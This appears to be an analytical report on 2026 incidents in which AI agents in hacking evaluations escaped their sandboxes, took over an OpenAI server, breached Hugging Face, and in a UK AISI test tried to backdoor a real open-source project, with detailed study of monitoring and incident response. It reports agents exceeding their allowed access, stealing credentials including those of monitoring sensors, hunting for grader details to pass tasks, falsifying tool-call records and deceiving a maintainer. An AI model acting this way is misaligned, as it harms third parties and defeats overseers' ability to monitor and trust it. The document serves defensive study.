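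The responders appear to have missed the administrator takeover, because OpenAI says it first found evidence of the takeover during the later investigation. On 29 June, two days after the decision to let the run continue, agents ran their own code on Artifactory for the first time.

### 5 to 8 July: rebuilding the server and restarting the tests

The agents eventually produced so much traffic that Artifactory stopped working late on 4 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and responders trying to restore the service found an unauthorised account and repositories, along with added scripts that could run commands. They took the server offline the same day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

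A rebuilt Artifactory was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions, restricted the requests that agents could make, and reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents again reached the public internet through the new server, less than 47 hours after it came online.

The repair mostly addressed the flaw the agents had used, not their behaviour. ExploitGym still contained tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed on the message board. After the restart, agents with the same habits therefore faced the same obstacles, and a server in their environment could still reach the internet.

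OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, adds that the wider implications of the unintended internet access were not yet understood. Yet a team had seen both the message board and the internet access in late May, and the responders of 27 June had identified the message board. The preserved storage presumably contained the messages too.

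Restarting evaluations probably mattered more than the advice of 27 June. Stopping the June run would have ended only that run, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July. Evaluations were paused until then, so a longer pause would have prevented the attack.

### Eleven days without an alert

OpenAI lists no alert from its own monitoring between 5 July and 19 July, although its agents were outside their sandboxes for more than 11 of those days. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls refused a connection an agent attempted from the machine around its sandbox, and the agent then went through Artifactory. OpenAI does not mention an alert about the refused connection.

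The agents also left records on Artifactory itself. By 20 July, the part of the server they used as their main message board contained about 20 million files and directories, all created since the rebuild two weeks earlier. A simple limit on the number of new entries might have caught this, particularly as the volume of the agents' activity had brought the same service down on 4 July.

Agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. OpenAI's alert of 19 July came 7 days and 20 hours after that first command. This is shorter than the 14-day median dwell time Mandiant reported for 2025, but the agents had gained most of their access in about half a day.

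Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI also had reason to search its own records, because its agents had taken over an internal server about three weeks earlier. Searching Artifactory's outgoing requests for Hugging Face addresses might have revealed the agents' connection to the intrusion three days earlier.

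### 19 July by the clock

The alert that finally led to the agents being stopped concerned OpenAI's own systems. It flagged unusual calls, made under Artifactory's roles, to the services that manage identities and permissions.

| Time | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises the alert | |
| 14:43 | Agents steal access tokens and use cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
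| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine that hosts Artifactory | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new Artifactory administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:34 | An agent solves the test task it was given | 5 h 31 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |
| 00:55, 20 July | Responders delete the administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

Five and a half hours is quick for a human investigation of an ambiguous alert; the State Department took four days in 2023. But agents gained their deepest access to OpenAI's systems during those hours, and stopping them within two and a half hours would have prevented them from reading the secrets. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the same tool had raised the alert.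 OpenAI does not report that agents used these credentials. If they had, they might have been able to interfere with the records that responders were relying on.

Stopping the agents also took longer than it appears from the table. OpenAI had fully blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July. It reported that it had shut down all work on the internal model's family by 23 July, and it stopped all training and use of the model itself on 25 July.

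On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to replace them and learned that it had already replaced two during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account in its investigation. In his weblog post *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Either company could have searched for the matching identifiers earlier if it had known to ask the other.

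### Where the response failed

The five dates differ greatly between the three episodes:

| | Outside access, May | Server takeover, June | Hugging Face intrusion, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13 May (first use of another person's token) | 26 June | 10 July (first use of the stolen accounts) |
| First signal | About 26 May | 27 June | 16 July (Hugging Face's announcement) |
| Recognition | No date in OpenAI's account | 5 July | 20 July |
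| Containment | 5 July for Artifactory, 20 July for WebCache | 5 July | 13 July by Hugging Face, from 19 July by OpenAI |
| Notification | None mentioned | 6 July, to JFrog | 20 July |

OpenAI began stopping the runs 54 days after its team's first observation and 22 days after the port-sweep alert. Slow detection does not explain delays that long. The company had a signal within about two weeks in May and within about a day in June. Its monitoring failed badly only between 8 and 19 July, when it missed agents that were active on a very large scale.

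The main problem on 27 June and 5 July was how responders interpreted what they saw. They saw agents acting outside their task and treated it first as normal for a hacking test, then as a flaw in JFrog's software. Both explanations were partly true, which is probably why nobody looked further. The software did have a flaw that needed fixing.

The facts that would have corrected these readings were in the company but had not reached the people making decisions. OpenAI's leaders could have recognised the May observation, the June investigation and the July takeover as one continuing pattern. Better detectors would not have fixed this failure of escalation, because each new alert would have gone to people who had not heard about the previous ones.

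It is harder to judge whether responders had the authority to stop the runs. Staff advised on 27 June that a stop was not required, but the advice does not show who would have ordered one. OpenAI now promises to clarify who may pause or end such activity, which suggests that this was unclear at the time. Responders used that authority on 19 July, but they lacked a fast way to find and halt every affected run.

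### Hindsight and its critics

OpenAI writes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post of the same day, OpenAI writes "should" instead of "could" and admits that weaknesses in response and escalation contributed to the incident. News coverage was blunter. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that the company "missed and failed to act on", and CyberScoop stresses that OpenAI took Artifactory offline only after it had failed.

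OpenAI had reasons to keep the tests paused without predicting what the agents would do next. The internet access that the team saw in May was already disallowed, and by 5 July responders knew that agents had gained administrator rights on a server that OpenAI had provided for downloading packages. Staff can fairly be excused for not predicting in June that hundreds of agents would break into another company, since OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

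*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises the technical report for including essentially no quotations from the models' reasoning and none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. The blog post does quote the models at length. For anyone trying to learn from the case, the missing employees' reasoning is the more serious gap. The person on call on 27 June may have lacked information, followed a written rule, or hesitated to interrupt colleagues' research, and each would call for a different remedy. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so it may yet explain the decision.

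### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI also let outsiders study the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices between 30 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI.

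The investigators' seven agreed questions concerned the agents: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym contributed. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise, OpenAI's own investigation and remedies, and the events of May and 19 July. They therefore did not assess why the alerts failed to stop the agents, and their investigation does not independently confirm OpenAI's account of the decisions involved.

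About 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. An estimated 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reasoning of most of these agents showed that they were looking for information about how the automated scorer worked, in the hope of passing tasks they believed to be impossible. Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined it quickly. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

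The investigation also shows how much a log review depends on who selects the logs. Wijk and colleagues started with about 80 transcripts chosen by OpenAI and soon had about 285. Their analysis suggested that they were still missing most of the relevant activity, and OpenAI's own check found that they had roughly 30% of it. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test how complete the larger set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They found it for 93 and could link another six to a likely author. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Each visit substantially changed their report, so it would have been much less reliable if the investigation had ended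 after the planned two days.

They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not question the internal model. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so they had to reconstruct them. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. They noticed no deliberate deception in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

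The investigators found that agents had falsified some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, which affects how far a reviewer can trust a trajectory. In these cases, the record showed a command or output that was not the real one. The cases they found were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set them up were visible. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read a different log from the one the investigators received. In either case, a reviewer who compared the trajectory with records from a host sensor would have a better chance of noticing a falsification.

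A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objects that OpenAI took credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The commenter wants investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates transport accidents. Wijk and colleagues themselves call the investigation an excellent precedent. The two views are compatible because OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts but excluded questions about its own decisions.

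### Changes to infrastructure monitoring

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning and is changing how it monitors the infrastructure around them. It says many of these measures are still in progress.

The first change is a common monitoring baseline. Every research environment is to produce the same basic records of identities and permissions, network traffic, and the control plane (the part of a cloud system through which users create machines and change settings). Analysts could then search all environments at once. This would have helped most with the events of 19 July, when agents created cloud resources and called identity services. The administrator accounts of 26 June existed inside Artifactory, so a platform-level baseline might miss similar accounts unless it also collects the application's own log.

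OpenAI is also installing more host sensors to detect unusual workloads and programs that gain higher privileges. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, which is the kind of event such sensors record. The theft of the monitoring tool's credentials shows why the sensors' credentials should not be accessible from the monitored machines. OpenAI makes the more general point that controls must be independent of one another because agents may attack the controls.

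Tripwires suit this case well because the agents collected every credential they could find. If a decoy key had been left on Artifactory or among the 956 secrets, an attempt to sign in with it would have been a much clearer warning than a port sweep during a hacking test. Such an alert might have been harder to dismiss on 27 June.

Automated probers are programs that regularly test whether a control still works, for example by trying to reach a forbidden address from inside a sandbox. But they test only the routes somebody has programmed. At 12:56 UTC on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed. A prober making the same attempts would have reported that the control was working, but agents found another way out about 35 hours later. OpenAI also plans to have its own models search continuously for weaknesses, which should find more unexpected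 routes but cannot show that none remain.

OpenAI is adding monitoring to the connections it allows, to detect intrusions, data leaving the environment and unusual traffic volume. This matters because the agents' traffic passed through an approved server, and a list of permitted destinations offers little protection against such traffic.

The last tool is meant to shorten the time between an alert and a stop. It would let responders find and halt runs by workload type, agent type or evaluation task, instead of tracing each run separately. OpenAI is pairing it with clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Such a tool depends on a complete inventory of what is running. On 29 July, six days after reporting that all work on the internal model's family had been shut down, OpenAI found another version from that family still in use at low traffic.

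## Hugging Face, July 2026: detection and reconstruction by the victim

Hugging Face's monitoring raised an alert while OpenAI's agents were breaking into its systems, but OpenAI's monitoring did not. The agents got in through the processing that Hugging Face's servers run on datasets uploaded by users. Most of their activity fell on the weekend of 11 and 12 July, and responders cut them off on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, four days before the two companies connected the intrusion with OpenAI's tests. It published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

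### Which signals raised the alarm

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in the output of its anomaly detection. The company says it detected the intrusion by correlating several signals, since single alerts would have been easy to miss. SANS, which trains security staff, writes that the agents' early reconnaissance appeared as low-confidence probes, each below the threshold for escalation.

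Correlating alerts helps because false alarms rarely coincide. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company runs 1,000 processing workers and has four detection rules, each of which fires by mistake on any given worker in one hour out of every 100. Together the rules produce 960 false alerts a day. But if their errors are independent, three or more rules would fire by mistake on the same worker in the same hour only about once in ten days. In practice this would happen more often, because one software update can set off several rules at once.

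The warning probably reached people late. In its disclosure, Hugging Face says only that it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", without giving the time of the first alert. However, one of its repairs was to speed up alerting, so that a serious warning is now supposed to reach someone on duty within minutes, even at weekends. Its alerts probably did not work that way before. About two thirds of the actions the company later reconstructed took place on the Saturday and Sunday.

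Secondary accounts are more direct, but they disagree about what failed. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT company noze, reports that several layers of monitoring produced signals, but that the system did not raise their severity as it should have and nothing combined them while the attack was running. According to TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the software did combine the signals but then failed to alert the on-call team. Hugging Face's own statement about correlation fits the second account better. Both could be right if the software combined the signals only late in the weekend. In either case, the detectors produced signals and the delay came afterwards, as it had at OpenAI in June. However, OpenAI's staff had looked at their alert and decided not to stop the run, whereas Hugging Face's staff may not have seen theirs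 in time.

| | Hugging Face's dates |
|---|---|
| Start | 10 July (first use of the stolen accounts); 11 July, 16:07 UTC (first command on a server) |
| First signal | During the intrusion, with no hour given in the disclosure |
| Recognition | By 13 July |
| Containment | 13 July |
| Notification | 16 July, by public disclosure |

The last action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after its team had cut network access and 46 hours after the agents' first command on one of its servers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* puts the time inside at about two and a half days, perhaps because it counts from an earlier step. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, which TechTrenches mistakenly gives as the date of containment.

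Two days is much shorter than the 14-day median in Mandiant's cases, but it was far too long here. According to noze's summary, the agents had full control of one machine at 19:53 on the Saturday and administrator rights in several clusters at 22:43, less than seven hours after their first command. They kept some of that access for most of the next two days.

### Four stages and the records they leave

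Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, has matched the stages of the intrusion to its own detection rules. It worked from public reports and replayed the attack through one of its products with mock data, and it does not claim complete coverage. The mapping shows that rules for such behaviour exist, but not whether they would have fired in time on Hugging Face's systems or how many false alerts they would have raised there on an ordinary day.

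| Stage | Where such activity leaves records | An ordinary rule that could have fired |
|---|---|---|
| File disclosure: a malicious dataset makes a worker return local files, including secrets | API logs and the worker's own log | One dataset causes repeated refused requests |
| Code execution: a dataset makes a worker run the agents' code | Process records from the host or container | A dataset worker starts a shell or a download tool |
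| Credential theft: the agents collect cloud and cluster credentials | Audit logs of the cluster and the cloud account | One identity reads many stored secrets in quick succession |
| Movement between clusters: the agents sign in elsewhere with what they took | Sign-in logs, audit logs, network flow records | A key is in use from an address never seen with it before |

Hugging Face has named some of the logs it relied on. The named logs came mainly from the machines that process datasets, the API and the containers, according to the summary of the technical timeline reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). These logs best fit the first two stages. Investigators usually look for the other two in the cluster and cloud logs in the table.

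File disclosure was probably the hardest stage to detect directly, because it does not require a new program to start, which is what Elastic's rules for the initial access mostly look for. Elastic notes that the agents had first tried to make the worker contact an internal cloud service that hands out credentials, but a list of permitted addresses blocked them. A genuine dataset has little reason to make such a request, so even one blocked request should have triggered an alert. OpenAI's outbound controls had also refused a connection on 9 July, apparently without anyone following it up.

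A rule for code execution should be more reliable, because a dataset worker rarely needs to open a shell. Elastic advises keeping such rules active even when the program that starts the shell is approved. This is sensible because the harmful commands ran under the worker's legitimate identity. The same rule would produce many more false alarms on machines that build software, where scripts and downloads are routine.

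The third stage left larger traces. Hugging Face runs its containers with Kubernetes, software that distributes them across a cluster of machines. At 19:53 the agents created a container with access to its host machine's files, and from there spread to eleven machines. A cluster's audit log can record who created such a container and when. Some maintenance tools need the same access, but a company can list those tools in advance.

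By the last stage the agents were using valid credentials. A configuration mistake had given one shared connector administrator rights in several clusters, so a single stolen credential gave the agents access to all of them. The agents also took a key for signing identity tokens, which let them issue their own tokens, as Storm-0558 had done with Microsoft's key in 2023. Rules that count failed logins don't detect this kind of access.

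The source of network activity is a more useful signal to a victim than to an agent's operator, because the operator's legitimate jobs run on the same machines as the misbehaving ones. For Hugging Face, a service key used from an unfamiliar outside network would have been an anomaly. However, noze reports that the agents connected one of the compromised machines to the company's private network at 21:23 on the Saturday. The next day they also joined that network from their outside base and reached 181 enrolled devices. After that, much of their traffic would have come from an internal address.

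The agents' communications also blended into ordinary web traffic, though perhaps only because public services were all they had available. They exchanged commands and data through text-sharing sites, file-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself, none of which would have been on a list of malicious addresses. Elastic suggests instead flagging destinations that are new for a particular worker, a narrow form of anomaly detection.

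### Cutting the agents off

Closing the agents' entry point was not enough to contain them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that they changed routes and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a path. Their processes on eleven machines could also restart automatically, so stopping a single one achieved little.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, removed the agents' foothold, and rebuilt the compromised machines. It revoked the credentials it knew to be affected and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on which containers its clusters accept. The company reported the incident to law enforcement, hired outside forensic specialists, and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

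Hugging Face needed a nearly complete list of stolen credentials for this, because the agents could have used any it missed to return. It got the list from the reconstruction.

### Reconstructing 17,613 actions

Much of the evidence came from a third party's sandbox on the cloud platform Modal, which the agents had taken over before attacking Hugging Face and used as a base. Hugging Face's responders retrieved some of the agents' logs from the sandbox while they were working to stop the intrusion. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Modal's technology chief said that a customer had left the sandbox open to anyone on the internet and that the platform itself was not compromised.

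These logs contained the attacker's own record of its commands, which victims rarely get. Hugging Face mapped the entries to shell commands and to answers submitted to the ExploitGym test, then matched them with its platform logs. A command in the agents' record and its effect in the platform logs could confirm each other. Neither record was complete, and the company describes its total as the actions it was "able to recover".

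Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay, counts 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters and nine phases. The noze summary gives the number for each day:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's environment, setting up the outside base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering the clusters, gaining administrator rights |
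| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network, use of stolen credentials, access to source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, attempts to keep access, cleaning up |

At least 28% of the actions therefore came before the first command on a Hugging Face server. The total covers the whole campaign, only part of which was visible to Hugging Face's monitoring at the time.

At one minute per action, one analyst would need 294 hours, or about 37 working days, to read the whole log by hand. Reading one entry per cluster would still take 105 hours. Hugging Face instead ran its own AI agents over the log. They put the events in order, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from misleading activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. The first disclosure did appear only three days after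 the last recovered action, though the full technical timeline took another 11 days.

Some of the log was unreadable at first because the agents had split, compressed and encrypted what they sent. According to noze, a simple search for stolen secrets found only 25% of those that investigators later recovered by decoding the data. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials found by the simple search, three quarters of the ones it later identified could have stayed valid. Storing everything was not enough, because an ordinary search could not find evidence that had been in the logs from the start.

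The log also contained a lot of misleading material. SANS describes events mixed with the agents' monologues and with benchmark code that resembled rootkits, which are tools for hiding an intruder's presence. In its July disclosure, Hugging Face assumed that somebody had directed the attack and called some of the activity a decoy. Much of that activity may have been a by-product of agents also working on a hacking test. An analyst who takes all of the log at face value could report malware that was never installed, and an analysis model could make the same mistake faster. Analysts can check a reconstruction by picking actions from it at random and tracing them by hand, as Wijk and colleagues did with messages at OpenAI.

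### What the victim could not establish

On 16 July Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it, or whether it was a hosted model with its restrictions removed or an open model running on the attacker's own machines. By 27 July OpenAI had come forward, and Hugging Face explained the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions, though it still presented this as an inference from the agents' behaviour.

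Hugging Face also could not determine the number of agents. Its timeline describes "the agent" in the singular, whereas Redwood Research later put the number that attacked the company at about 700. Many agents working through one outside base can look like a single intruder. One hint, which Elastic attributes to Hugging Face's responders, was that the intruder often repeated actions that had already succeeded. This could mean that several agents were working in parallel or that one agent had lost track of its work, and settling the question required OpenAI's trajectories.

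The conclusions about damage cover specific harms and do not rule out others. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the ExploitGym and CyberGym tests. The agents also read an internal database and some records of search queries. According to noze, network flow records ruled out bulk copying of the database. Such records mainly measure volume, so they are much weaker evidence against the copying of a few entries. The agents had also gained permission to change source code. Hugging Face reviewed the code and found no unauthorised changes, and its published packages matched their expected fingerprints. The fingerprint comparison is strong evidence because it does not depend on reconstructing every action the agents took.

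No outside investigation has confirmed the extent of the intrusion, as noze pointed out after the July timeline. Later work by Wijk and colleagues excluded this question. HiddenLayer, a security company whose researchers recovered some of the agents' files from public repositories, calls both companies' accounts thorough but notes that they were reconstructed from what remained in logging systems.

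### Hosted models refuse the evidence

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models through their providers' APIs. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Fable, both from Anthropic. Useful requests had to include real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters could not tell a responder from an attacker.

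Responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model for others to run on their own machines. Hugging Face ran a compressed version on its own infrastructure and used it to decode the agents' data and build an interface for examining the traces. Running the model locally also kept the log inside the company. The log contained stolen credentials, some of which might still have worked.

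Hugging Face complained that usage policies had blocked the defenders but not the attacker. It did not yet know that OpenAI had deliberately turned off its usual filters for the test. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. If a provider accepted anyone's claim to be responding to an incident, attackers could make the same claim and get help with malicious code.

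Vetting users beforehand is one possible compromise. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* points to programmes through which OpenAI and Anthropic give approved users access to their most capable models for security work. SANS doubts that this is enough: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." This case supports SANS, because even a one-day application would have taken longer than the agents took to move from a single worker to several clusters. Approval before an incident avoids that delay, but responders would still have to send the evidence to an outside company.

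The refusals did not prevent the investigation, and Hugging Face does not say how many hours it lost to them. The company was unusually well prepared to work around them because it had the hardware and staff to run a large model at short notice. A smaller victim might have had neither. One reader asked in a comment under the disclosure whether a company without such hardware could analyse an attack like this. Another replied that a few small machines would be enough, but gave no test results.

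### How the two investigations met

The two companies learned from their exchange on 20 July that they were investigating the same incident, because the stolen credentials, the name of OpenAI's package server, and an outside storage account all matched.

A stolen credential is especially useful for matching the two companies' records because it is unique and both companies have a reason to record it. Hugging Face knew which credentials it had issued and withdrawn, and OpenAI knew which ones its agents had stored. A server name is also distinctive, but an outsider may not recognise an internal one. Timestamps alone would have been much weaker evidence.

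The match could have come sooner if Hugging Face had published identifiers on 16 July. Its disclosure contained no addresses, server names or account names, so a company checking its own systems had little to search for beyond Hugging Face's name and the dates. FireEye had published indicators one day after informing SolarWinds. Hugging Face had reason to be cautious, because publishing the details could have exposed the third parties whose accounts and machines the agents had used, or directed blame at them. It could still have given the identifiers privately to AI developers and cloud providers. OpenAI was already in contact with Hugging Face as a customer, from 16 July according to the timeline Willison took from an OpenAI talk, or from 17 July according to Fortune's.

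### More evidence, less time

Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". The number of attempts had changed, but the company does not claim that the weaknesses were new. On 11 July the agents averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds over the whole day. Fortune (2026) reported that most of their actions in the campaign failed.

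So many failures should make detection easier. Human intruders who want to stay hidden avoid failed attempts, but these agents made thousands. Even if only one action in 1,000 had raised an alert, the campaign would have produced about 18 alerts. Elastic lists other signs that responders noticed, such as search terms from the benchmark and skilled steps followed by malformed commands. It recommends using these signs only as supporting evidence, because ordinary automated jobs can also fail and retry.

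Tripwires such as decoy credentials would have suited both this case and OpenAI's. SANS recommends decoy credentials because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. Hugging Face would not have had to correlate an alert from a decoy with other signals.

The shorter time available to respond is harder to make up for. Suppose an alert had reached a person at 16:07 on the Saturday, when the agents ran their first command on a server. If Hugging Face had then taken as long as OpenAI took on 19 July between its alert and the first stop, it would have acted at 21:41. By then the agents would have controlled a machine for almost two hours and joined the private network, but would not yet have had administrator rights across the clusters. To prevent the agents from taking control of the machine, responders would have had to act within 3 hours and 46 minutes of the alert.

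Hugging Face now promises to page someone within minutes, which makes this possible, but people still have to investigate at human speed. Software could save more time by automatically disconnecting a dataset worker when several strong signals coincide on it, before anyone reads the alert. A mistaken block would delay some dataset processing until a person restored the connection. Disconnecting the shared connector would be riskier because several clusters depended on it.

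## The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test: detection by unusual data transfers

On 28 July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its hacking tests were acting against real people and organisations on the internet. It stopped them about an hour after its security monitoring raised an alert. OpenAI had needed five and a half hours to begin stopping its runs on 19 July.

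AISI ran the test 122 times across seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, according to its *Incident Report*, posted on 4 August. Cyber ranges are simulated company networks for practising intrusions. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for security work, accounted for 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35, and the other five models for the remaining 44.

The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a protected piece of data, known as a flag. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. To measure the models' full ability, it had also switched off their cyber classifiers,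 the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Each run had its own virtual machine, isolated from AISI's other systems. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, so a sensor designed to detect only escapes would have found nothing.

### Why a simple alarm would not have worked

An alarm on any outside connection suits a sandbox with no internet access, but in this test every agent that downloaded a tool would have set it off. If every agent downloaded one, the alarm would have fired in 122 runs, and 10 of those contained unauthorised activity, a precision of 8%. Analysts could not have used the alarm to decide which runs to read first. An agent downloading a program from GitHub, a site where developers share code, connects to the same place as an agent submitting malicious code there, and because the traffic is encrypted, a flow record doesn't show which of the two happened.

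AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving one test machine through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of traffic by passing it through a chain of relays. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* explains that the traffic looked odd because the agents already had legitimate internet access. One agent used Tor because GitHub restricted some of what it was trying to do.

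The team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI then stopped all related tests, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models.

| | AISI's dates |
|---|---|
| Start | 25 July (runs began; AISI dates the unauthorised activity to 25–28 July) |
| First signal | 28 July, in the morning |
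| Recognition | 28 July, soon after the alert |
| Containment | 28 July, within about an hour of the alert |
| Notification | Before 4 August for GitHub; 3 August for OpenAI |

OpenAI, which had developed a model involved but was not a victim, heard about the incident six days after AISI recognised it. AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users whom the agents had contacted, but does not say when.

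The hour is measured from the alert, not from the start of the activity. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours trying to get its code accepted, so at least 33 of those hours must have passed before the alert. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* links the Tor traffic to setting up fake GitHub accounts, which the agent needed before it could propose the code. The first Tor traffic may therefore have gone unnoticed for more than a day. AISI attributes the detection to general monitoring "after the fact".

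A bystander on GitHub probably noticed the malicious code before AISI did, because the agent had time to deny the accusation, rewrite its code and post support from a second account. The maintainer refused the change. The bystander and the maintainer would have had difficulty knowing whom to warn, since the accounts were fake and Tor hid where the traffic came from.

Once the alert arrived, AISI had advantages over OpenAI because it had only 122 runs to stop and the people who read the suspicious run were in charge of the test. But stopping the agents did not remove what they had left on GitHub, and AISI needed GitHub's help to clean it up.

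### How a volume anomaly is computed

AISI describes the signal as "unusual data transfers" but does not give a volume, baseline or threshold in its post. The route the data took, rather than the amount, may have triggered the alert. A detector that measures volume could also have found this traffic, depending on how it grouped the data.

Such a detector adds up the bytes each machine sends in a fixed period, such as an hour, and compares the total with earlier periods. It counts uploads separately from downloads because an agent fetching tools may have good reason to download a lot. A threshold based on the average and standard deviation, like the earlier one for agents' downloads, works badly if most hours are quiet and a few are very busy.

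In an invented example, a machine uploaded 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 40 megabytes in seven earlier hours. The 40-megabyte hour raises the average to 9 megabytes and the standard deviation to 13.7. A new upload of 30 megabytes is then only 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so it would not raise an alert under any usual threshold.

The median, the middle value, is much less sensitive to one busy hour. Here it is 4. The seven values differ from it by 2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 36, and the median of those differences, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 1. The detector can then use this score:

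score = (upload − median) / (1.48 × MAD)

The factor 1.48 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when the data follow a bell curve. The 30-megabyte upload now scores 17.6. With an alert threshold of 5, any upload above 11.4 megabytes raises an alert. The earlier hour with 40 megabytes of uploads would also have raised one, so the greater sensitivity would have caused a false alarm if that upload was legitimate.

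A useful baseline needs far more than seven hours of data, and the data has to come from comparable work. Building one would have been difficult in AISI's test because one of the ranges was new and the seven models may have uploaded very different amounts.

Grouping traffic by route makes the detector more sensitive. If the machine in the example uploads 5 megabytes in an hour, 1 of them through Tor, the total scores only 0.7. But if no earlier run used Tor, the median and the MAD for Tor traffic are both zero, and the formula would divide by zero. The sensible replacement for the volume test is then a fixed rule that flags any Tor traffic, however small the transfer.

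### Which actions would have been too quiet

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one run. The Hacker News warns against using these counts to compare the two models, because AISI has not established that it tested them under matching conditions.

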